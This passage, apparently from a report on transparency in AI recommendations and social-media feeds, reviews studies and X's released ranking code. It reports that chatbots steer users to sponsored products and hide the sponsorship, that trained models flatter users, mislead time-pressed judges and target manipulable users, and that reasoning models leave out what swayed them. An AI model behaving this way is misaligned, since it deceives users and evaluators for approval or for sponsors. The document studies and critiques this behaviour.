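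Maier and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth in a test of GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent had little effect on the rate of sponsored recommendations, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 percentage points. A user who mentions her salary may therefore get a more expensive recommendation.

### Whether people notice

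Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and gave it to 179 people for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories. Some participants saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained them.

Most participants shown adverts noticed that the chatbot mentioned brands, but fewer recognised this as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only a few clicked on it. Participants rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none. But when a language model graded answers from a similar chatbot, the version with adverts scored lower in every category. Once participants learned about the adverts, they called the practice manipulative.

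Software can also influence what people think by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side. Its suggestions shifted both what they wrote and their answers to a later survey toward that side.

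Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). Most participants were unaware of the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task, "and nothing helped."

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of commercial steering. In the study, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

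Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
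| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Adding a warning and labels then reduced its success by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Most people who missed the promotion had noticed no bias. Of the 22 per cent who suspected the openly persuasive chatbot, most could name a book it had promoted. Because every version promoted something, the experiment couldn't measure how often people would suspect a neutral chatbot, which is needed to calculate d′.

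The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every case, but this praise didn't predict whether people chose one. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the link between tactics and choices may partly reflect which customers were easier to persuade.

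It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, but most people took the dollar whichever system they had used. The catalogue also came from lists of readers' favourites, so a randomly promoted book may have been nearly as good as another. Among participants whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points when the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

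They had also asked participants not to look books up elsewhere. Real customers can open another tab, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 61 per cent would remain if participants could do the same.

### Political steering

Instructing a model to persuade made a similar difference in political experiments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots told to argue for one side shifted people's stated political attitudes, while a balanced conversation had no measurable effect.

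*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises two other studies. Fisher and colleagues found that partisan chatbots changed how people would divide a public budget, even when the chatbot's politics opposed their own, and that recognising the bias gave them little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded best when they packed their answers with information. The more persuasive versions could also be less accurate, so a long, detailed answer doesn't show that the advice is sound.

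*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that attacks on a chatbot's political neutrality made the chatbot less persuasive, which gives more hope that awareness helps. But that kind of distrust also makes a chatbot less persuasive when it is correcting a false belief, so it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad.

### Approval as a training signal

A chatbot might give poor advice because of its training as well as its sponsors. Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, and Lang and colleagues' equation shows how a system can gain approval by looking better without being better.

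Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People with limited time checked a model's answers to questions about long passages and the programs it wrote. After training on approval, the model was no better at either task, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

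Average results across users can hide the manipulation of a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Some chatbots learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, chatbots learned to recognise and target them. They behaved well with everyone else, so a typical user who tested such a chatbot would find nothing wrong.

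OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

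The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release. In August 2025 it reported that, in its own test, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts written to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

Users can't reliably check such claims by intuition. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair" when the models had merely echoed their views. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people. A plain notice that the adviser was an AI had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings about sycophancy reduced trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and had little effect on whether the advice influenced people.

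### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A user who doubts a recommendation is likely to ask the chatbot to justify it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers knew part of the cause and could look for it in the written reasoning. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

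The flight experiments are a commercial equivalent, because the researchers themselves wrote the instruction to favour sponsors. In one test, the user asked to book with a particular airline, and the model could bring up a sponsored rival. When the models recommended the sponsored flight, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 failed 89 per cent of the time.

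Maier and colleagues found a clue to how this happens while fixing an error in their scoring. The list of sponsors from the system prompt appeared in the models' working notes but was often missing from their answers, so the user got an explanation that left out a relevant fact.

The reasons an assistant gives may still be true of the product. Wu and colleagues found that models rarely lied about a flight's features, though some described the sponsored flight very favorably. In Kulesza's terms, such an explanation can be sound but badly incomplete. A user who confirms that a flight leaves at nine still can't conclude that the assistant chose it for that reason.

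### Asking again with one thing changed

A user can learn more about why an assistant chose something by changing the question than by asking for reasons. This resembles the deletion test for explanations but is easier to run, because she can start a new chat as often as she likes. If she first switches off the assistant's memory or, in ChatGPT, uses a Temporary Chat, earlier answers won't affect later ones.

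Suppose she wants a quiet cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat and has narrowed the choice to three invented models. The Halden, from a famous maker, costs £320. The Brisk costs £210 and has nearly identical specifications. The Ostara costs £180 but is louder. She writes down the facts about each in the same plain style, adds "I'm leaning towards the Halden" and asks for one recommendation. She does this in ten new chats, because a chatbot's answers vary. Then she changes one feature of the question at a time and asks each new version ten times.

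| Version of the question | Halden | Brisk | Ostara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the Halden listed first | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Halden listed last | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Letters instead of brand names | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| "I'm leaning towards the Brisk" | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Original question, second assistant | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Only the brand names made a clear difference. If they had no effect, a gap as wide as 9 against 3 would occur about 2 per cent of the time. She made four comparisons, so the chance of at least one such misleading result is higher, and she should repeat the version with letters before relying on the result. The small changes in the other rows could easily be chance. The chatbot may flatter her a little, but ten chats are too few to establish that.

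The second assistant agreed with the first, but two assistants trained on mostly the same web pages can share a bias toward a famous name. She should give the second assistant the version with letters too.

The chatbot may have a good reason to prefer the name. Halden may offer a longer guarantee or sell spare parts for years. She can add those facts to the version with letters and ask again. If the chatbot now picks the Halden, its preference may have been justified. If it still doesn't, the name itself influenced the recommendation, but she can't tell whether that was because of the maker's fame or a sponsorship deal.

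| Change | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | A habit of favouring whatever comes first | A preference for a particular product, wherever it appears |
| Hide the brand names | Favour for a famous or sponsored name | Favour the model can still apply by recognising a product from its specifications |
| Reverse her stated leaning | Flattery | Promotion that ignores what she wants |
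| Ask a second assistant | One company's private deal or instructions | Biases that both assistants share |

Fifty chats are a lot of work for someone choosing a vacuum cleaner. Four chats with each version are enough if the assistant gives an answer in all four chats with one version and in none with the other, since a difference that large would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Smaller effects need more chats.

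Other changes address steering that these four would miss. She can leave out her income, because wealth strongly affected the flight recommendations. She can list everything she cares about at the start, so that the assistant's choice of questions matters less. Since chatbots in the book experiment disparaged the alternatives, she can also ask for equally long descriptions of all three products, with two drawbacks for each. None of these studies tested that last request, but it would at least make a one-sided answer easier to see.

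Maier and colleagues did test four short instructions that a user can add to her question.

| Added to the question | Sponsored flights recommended by the ten open models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

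They give the table most of the credit, but the best instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked nearly as well. It worked because price was the main difference between the flights. Vacuum cleaners also differ in weight, noise and battery life, so a buyer has to decide how much each matters to her before she can give the assistant a rule, and by then she may not need its recommendation.

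Every version of her question also mentions the same three products. If a fourth model that she has never heard of is better than both the Halden and the Brisk, reordering the three won't reveal it. She can ask each assistant for ten candidates before she mentions any, and compare their lists with one from a consumer magazine that buys the products it tests.

Asking a second assistant suits purchases that can wait. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user described financial distress. The two OpenAI models named a payday lender or payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A second assistant without such instructions might have suggested something better, but a person who needs rent money tonight is unlikely to ask one.

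## When the model is too complex to inspect: what released code shows

A shopper who hides the brand names from a chatbot may find that it favours one vacuum cleaner, but won't learn what in the software causes this. For a recommender system, published code might explain the cause. X is the best test case because it was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, and it has done so several times since.

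### What X has published

X's releases belong to two repositories, or public stores of code, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

| Release | What X published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the code behind For You | The trained models and many settings |
| September 2025 | A large update to the same repository, with new labels from Grok | The models, Grok's instructions and the live settings |
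| January and May 2026 | A new repository built round a Grok-based transformer, then a small trained model | The full-size model and the scoring weights |
| August 2026 | The weights, more filters, and 10 to 15 times as much code | The Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules |

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in 2023 that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Soon afterwards, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recount, a researcher named Messing replied in a blog post that the released code lacked the data, parameters and model features needed to explain the feed. He found some weights in a companion repository, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Under the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like, so claims about "the X algorithm" should specify the date they apply to.

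The new repository also changes what there is to read. The 2025 ranking model received hand-engineered features, which are measurements that an engineer has designed. One was a reputation score for each account, based on who follows it:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw score), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

Anyone can work out from this that doubling an account's raw score adds about 3.6 points, and can argue about whether it should. X says the 2026 code has no such features. Its transformer learns what matters from the sequence of posts a user has liked, answered or shared. Engineers still write the filters, set the weights and reduce the scores of repeated authors, and X claims to have removed only "most" of its other rules of thumb. But the part of the system that estimates whether a post suits a reader now has fewer written rules that people can read and dispute.

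### Running the small model

The model that X added in May 2026 is a miniature version of Phoenix, its ranking system. It has two layers and represents each item as 256 numbers. With the accompanying script, a programmer can retrieve posts and then rank them on her own computer, the same two steps, in the same order, that X says it uses in production.

She can use it to test some of X's claims about the design. For example, X writes that the model scores each post independently of the other candidates. She can score one post beside ten others, then beside a different ten, and check whether the post's predicted probabilities stay the same. She can also remove one like from an invented history and see which predictions change.

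She can't use it to find out why a post appeared in her own feed. If the miniature ranks a post tenth and the app shows it third, the full-size model may have learned something the miniature didn't, or the app may have had other posts to choose from or a longer record of her behaviour. The miniature also goes out of date as people and posts change, because most of the 3-gigabyte archive is presumably tables that turn particular accounts and posts into numbers. A standard transformer layer of this width holds about 12 × 256² learned numbers, so the miniature's two layers hold about 1.6 million and take up only about 6 megabytes.

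X went further in August. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scorer before the release. VietnamPlus' *Mạng xã hội X công khai mã nguồn thuật toán xếp hạng* also reports that people can run the ranking and scoring systems outside the company. This is good evidence that the published code works, but weaker evidence about the live feed, because a model learns its numbers from its training data, and researchers who train their own copy get their own numbers.

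Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk pledged in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches the published code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, points out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency fell short.

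Users can sometimes notice when a feed doesn't match the released code. X's 2025 code drops every post older than 48 hours before scoring, so a user who saw week-old posts throughout her ranked feed that year would have had reason to doubt that X was running it. She could have concluded little from seeing only recent posts, since most feeds favour them.

### Walking back from the feed

The most thorough reading so far covers the 2025 code, which is about 615,000 lines long. Few people had tried this before. A review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps.

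Bekavac and Mayer began with the code that assembles the finished timeline and worked backwards. They traced each decision to whatever produced it until they reached either a rule they could read or something X hadn't published, which they call a dead end. X's public statements helped them decide which components to look for, but they accepted claims about the code only if they could confirm them in the repository.

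They also checked whether the live product could reach each component. Programmers often leave old code in place, and X's repository still held three pipelines from 2023 that the 2025 feed no longer used. These pipelines refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the release, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The reachability check shows that the 2025 feed, at least as published, never calls those filters. Without that check, a reader who found them might conclude that X suppresses its rivals.

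Bekavac and Mayer then sorted the live components by how much an outsider can learn about them.

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | Drop posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | Lower the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to an outside system and the kind of answer it returns | Fetch Grok's labels for a post |
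| Opaque | A name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

### One reply's path through the code

They illustrate the tiers with a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow. The account has a blue badge, which X sells by subscription.

X's retrieval system first has to find the reply, using about 35 sources of posts from strangers. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies, and several sources query indexes that X hasn't published. Next, the reply has to be under 48 hours old, not a duplicate and not already seen, and an auditor can check these three rules completely.

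The system then adds information from outside services to the reply: the author's badge, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. A ranking model called Navi, also unpublished, predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds up the weighted predictions to get a ranking score. It multiplies this score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 per cent. These multipliers are the defaults in the code, and X can override them on its servers.

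After scoring, up to four filters can remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If the reply is not removed, the system places it in the timeline among adverts and suggested accounts. The code fixes the positions of these additions, but it also calls for a carousel of videos from a product missing from the release.

If the reply never appears, the auditor can check when it was posted to rule out its age as the cause. The 615,000 lines of released code show that the retrieval system could have missed it, Navi could have given it a low score, or Grok could have classified it as spam, but the code doesn't show which happened.

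### Thirteen dead ends

The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that builds the live feed, at the points where the important decisions are made. They include both ranking models, Grok's instructions, the selection of evergreen posts and the production values of the 30 ranking weights.

In the published code, all 30 weights default to 0. If X ran the code with those defaults, every post would score zero. For 22 of the weights, the code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell whether the behaviour each one weights helps or hurts a post. In the first section's invented example, changing one weight from 10 to 2 was enough to reverse the order of the posts. Another setting, off by default, adds different random noise to the weights for each user and day. If X turned it on, two people with identical histories could get different feeds from the same code.

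The blue badge shows how a readable rule can become unreadable. In the March 2023 code, the system multiplied the scores of badge holders' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else, and critics could quote those numbers. By 2025 those lines were gone, but the ranking model receives the badge as an input and may have learned to raise a post's score because of it, lower the score, or ignore the badge. Removing the rule may have ended the favouritism or only moved it into the model, where outsiders can't measure it.

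X has some good reasons to withhold material. Spammers would study a complete set of moderation rules, and rivals would copy a good ranking model. But outsiders can't judge whether either reason justifies a particular omission without seeing what was left out.

The newer system had an equivalent gap until X published its weights in the August 2026 release. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* shows that X put the August code in a repository that Bekavac and Mayer didn't examine. Their count of 13 therefore describes the 2025 code and may be too high or too low for the current code.

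### Labels written by a language model

Publishing weights doesn't show how Grok labels posts. When the Grok layer is on, the 2025 system attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam or low quality and a score for "slop", slang for worthless, usually AI-made material. Grok produces these labels and the ranking system receives the results, but the code doesn't define any of them.

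A written rule is easier to check. Anyone who knows when a post went up can apply the 48-hour limit and get the same result as X. To check a spam label, an auditor needs to know what Grok counts as spam, and the word "spam" is a poor guide. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which receives the label "safety blocklist" for blocked web addresses. The list includes the websites of the BBC, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press.

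Even with Grok's instructions and the model itself, an auditor might not get the same labels, because a language model can give different answers for the same post. Suppose Grok would label a borderline post as spam in 70 per cent of runs. X runs it once and stores the label. If the auditor then runs it once, her label will differ from the stored one 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even with the same model and instructions. She would need X's stored labels to know what happened to the post.

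Stored labels would also let her look for bias, which she can't do by reading code. She could ask people to pick out legitimate posts from the political left and right, without showing them the labels, and compare how often Grok had labelled those posts spam. If the true rates were 2 per cent for one side and 4 per cent for the other, she would need about 1,140 legitimate posts from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. She couldn't collect all these posts by scrolling, because X would have removed many of them from feeds.

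One of the 13 labels is a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics and it doesn't affect recommendations. Consistent with this, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or score in the release that uses the label. But the code can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, under that viewer's ID. This logging is off by default, and it's impossible to tell from the release whether X has turned it on or what other systems do with the records.

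X's "Under the Hood" page now lets some people see labels on their own posts. Kumari reports that it is open to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. An author who finds a spam label there knows more than the auditor in the earlier example, but she still doesn't know what led Grok to flag the post, because X withholds the systems that predict rule violations. People who only read posts have no labels to look up.

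### If X published everything

If X released the full-size model, every setting, Grok's instructions and the stored labels, auditors could investigate many of the open questions with experiments. To measure the effect of the blue badge, for example, an auditor could score 1,000 posts for the same viewers with and without the badge and compare the results. This would measure the badge's current effect on scores, but it would miss any readers that badge holders still get through followers they gained from the 2023 boosts.

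A user who had her own history and the day's candidate posts could rerun the ranking and get an exact counterfactual explanation of one post's rank, without having to trust the platform's explanation.

She still wouldn't have a general account of what the model had learned about her. Each rerun would give a separate answer, and even after a thousand of them, the model could respond differently to the next. Researchers are trying to summarise such models in three main ways.

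Sparse autoencoders work on a model that already exists. When a recommender processes a user and a post, it produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing individually. The autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns:

list ≈ (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the patterns it uses, so most strengths end up at zero. For example, if two patterns were (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), the list (0.8, 1.0) would be 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. Researchers then name a pattern by looking at the posts in which it is strongest. They might call (1, 0.5) "cookery" if its strongest posts are all recipes.

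The pattern's name is a guess, as "snowboarding" was when Instagram applied it to a skiing clip. Researchers can test the name by predicting which new posts will contain the pattern. They can also set the pattern's strength to zero and see whether recipes drop down the ranking. They need to test the patterns as a group too, because the rebuilt list is only approximate. If the model picks 50 posts using the original list but only 38 of them using the rebuilt one, the other 12 depended on something the patterns don't describe.

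A concept-based model first scores a post on concepts that people chose, such as "about food" or "angry", and then ranks the post using only those scores. A user can read the scores and correct them. The drawback is that the model is meant to use only information covered by those concepts, so it may miss something useful that its designers left out. If engineers train the whole system at once, however, the scores may come to encode extra information. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for "about food" could then carry different information to the ranking stage, though they look alike to a person.

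The third method replaces the numbers that describe a user with a paragraph, such as "likes slow crime dramas, dislikes gore". A language model writes the paragraph from the user's history and uses it to recommend items. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) found that such a system predicted ratings about as well as established recommenders for users with enough history. This is encouraging because the paragraph is a real cause of the recommendations and the user can edit it. If a platform showed the user a paragraph but still ranked items with her full history, the paragraph would be just another explanation that may not reflect how the platform ranked them.

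Accurate ratings also don't show that a person who reads the paragraph can predict what the system will do. Researchers could test this by showing people pairs of films and asking which one the system ranked higher. If readers of the paragraph got 71 per cent right, and people who picked the more popular film each time got 68 per cent, reading the paragraph would have improved on that simple guess by three percentage points.

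### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Some saw the formula, with the amount that each feature added to the price, and others saw only the model's prediction. Both groups received the same predictions.

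People who saw a short formula were better at working out what price the model would predict for a flat, but no better at deciding when to follow the prediction. For some odd flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who saw a formula were less likely to correct it than people who saw only the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the odd flats.

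The result may not transfer directly to feeds, because a feed usually has no right answer as a price does. It is still evidence against the idea that a platform can give users its formula and rely on them to find errors. A user studying X's weights could miss that half her feed is about one celebrity, which she might have noticed if she had just read the posts.

### A feed built to be inspected

MySky, a feed on the small social network Bluesky, tries to avoid the problem by offering users only a few choices. Bluesky lets anyone publish a ranking system that other users can choose. MySky's makers, who include Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, counted more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026.

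The settings panel follows the stages of an ordinary recommender. Users first divide the feed between four sources: people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics they have shown interest in, and popular posts. The shares must total 100 per cent, so raising one lowers the others. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel with these set to 30, 20, 25 and 25. Users then set the weights for "engaging" and "constructive" posts. Finally, penalties for repeated authors and topics spread similar posts out.

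This allows a calculation that no user of X can make from the app. Suppose MySky adds the two weighted scores, and two posts come from the same source.

| | Engaging | Constructive | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Post B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, B comes first. If the user moves the slider towards engagement, A overtakes B when the engagement weight passes about 0.57. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows her where each post came from and how much each part of the system contributed to its position, so she doesn't have to rely on arithmetic. The code is public, so a programmer can check that the panel reports the calculation correctly.

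She can't see why B got 0.6 for being constructive. That number comes from classifiers, programs trained to recognise qualities in text, and the current version builds on a set from Google's Jigsaw unit. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise a post's score, while scapegoating, generalisation, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The makers accept that anger can be constructive, but a classifier will sometimes fail to tell a tenant's justified fury at a landlord from an ordinary rant.

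If B is actually sarcastic and deserves only 0.3, its total with equal weights should be 0.40 and A should come first. Moving the slider changes how much all the classifier's judgments count, including the correct ones, but leaves the mistake uncorrected. The "engaging" score is also a learned prediction, from the same general kind of two-part network that X uses to search for posts. MySky is in effect a concept-based model with two concepts at the top, and users can see how it combines the two scores but not how it produces each one.

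A user can still test the constructive score better than she can test Grok's labels, because MySky shows her the score. She could rate 50 posts herself before opening the panel, then look at those where her ratings differ most from the classifier's. Some differences are inevitable, but if nearly all the posts the classifier rated lower than she did are angry complaints she considers fair, she has found a bias and can lower the score's weight.

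Stray and others ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. One of the most successful rankings promoted posts that bridge divides, demoted toxic ones, and reduced users' hostility towards political opponents. This gives some support to the aim behind MySky's score, but it doesn't show that the score is right about any given post or that MySky has the same effect on its own users.

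### What simplicity costs

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, whose work Bekavac and Mayer cite, managed to reproduce 12 neural recommendation methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Conceptually simple methods beat 11 of them. Platforms could still object that readable systems make worse recommendations, but the research evidence for this is weaker than the popularity of neural networks would suggest.

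Those networks are older and far smaller than the one behind X, and researchers tested them on stored data. Other studies have found that such tests are often flawed. The result shows that complexity alone doesn't prove that a model is good, but not that a simple rule could match X's transformer. A company that claims to need an opaque model should therefore have to compare it with a well-tuned simple one.

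The answer also depends on who measures quality. Chronological order is about as simple as a rule can be. Twitter's users spent less time with it than with engagement ranking, but those in Milli and colleagues' study liked its tweets almost as much. Giving up the ranking model would therefore have reduced quality substantially by the company's measure but very little by the users' own. However, chronological order also lets the most frequent posters fill the feed, and readers seldom discover anyone new.

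Slightly more complex rules can correct some of this. Willison (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that a developer known as spacecowboy runs from a gaming PC in his living room. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and recommends other posts they are liking. A user can understand that rule in one sentence, and if a post about trams appears, she can guess that people who share her tastes have been liking posts about trams. The feed costs $30 a month to run, and spacecowboy estimates that the machine could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users. MySky's fuller system costs thousands of dollars a month. Nobody has published a comparison of how much people like the two, so the saving is clearer than any loss in quality.

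The main drawback of some inspectable systems is the time they take to use. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes a study in which 15 Bluesky users built their own feeds with a tool called Bonsai over an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed the control, but they found it hard work to construct a feed from nothing. MySky spares people that work by starting them with equal weights for engagement and constructiveness. But anyone who never opens the panel gets the balance its makers chose, and DiResta and Kramer themselves warn of the "tremendous power in default settings".

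## Handing the evaluation to outside auditors

Some effects of a feed are too small for a user to detect from her own feed, even if she understands every slider on it. Political scientists often ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards supporters of the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. If a new ranking lowered everyone's rating by 2 degrees, no user would notice, because one person's rating could move that much within a morning. Ratings also differ between people, by perhaps 25 degrees, so a researcher who asked each person once would need about 2,450 people with the new ranking and 2,450 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

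A two-degree shift means little to one person but could matter across a whole electorate, so researchers, campaigners and regulators run tests that individual users can't run.

### What each kind of audit can establish

Most outside auditors can't read a platform's code and have to work from what it shows people. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such audits can show how a system behaves but not why. Degeling, Meßmer and Hohlfeld (2023) stress in their overview of the field that no single method covers every risk.

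| Method | What it can establish | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | How a feed responds to an exact pattern of behaviour | Few people behave like the script |
| Donated user data | What real people saw | Donors are unusual, and their data lack a comparison |
| Browser tools that reorder feeds | What a different order does to real people | They miss phones, and everyone else keeps the old feed |
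| Experiments run with the platform | What a change does to very large groups, on phones too | The company controls the access and can alter the feed midway |

Auditors using scripted accounts caught TikTok citing comments nobody had written. This shows the first method at its best, because the auditors knew everything the accounts had done. But a scripted account can't show how common an experience is. If one lingers on every sad video and ends up with a feed of little else, the auditor learns that the feed can do this, but not whether one user in ten lingers like that or one in 10,000.

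Donated data come from real people, who either request their records from the platform or install a plug-in that collects what they see. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* reports one expert's view that only auditing enthusiasts will install such plug-ins. This self-selection can distort the results. Suppose heavy users make up 10 per cent of a platform's users, and 20 per cent of the posts they see are harmful, compared with 2 per cent for everyone else. The true average is 3.8 per cent, but if heavy users make up 40 per cent of the donors, the average in the donated data will be 9.2 per cent. The auditor could correct for this if she knew the real share of heavy users, but only the platform knows that.

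A browser tool can also test how the order of a feed affects people. It intercepts posts on their way to the screen and sends them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order. Researchers randomly assign people to the new order or the old one, and send both groups' posts through the server so that everyone waits equally long. They don't need the platform's permission. However, they can change the feeds of only a few thousand people, whose friends keep posting for the old ranking. A browser experiment also can't measure how journalists and politicians might write differently if a platform changed everyone's feed.

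Platforms could run the best experiments themselves, since they have unlimited access to their software and know who their users are. Twitter published one such experiment in 2021. But when a company runs the experiment, outsiders have to trust its choice of what to test and publish.

### Switching the ranking off, and switching it on

In the largest experiment of this kind, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on both platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other.

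Meta's involvement made the scale possible but also raised doubts. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

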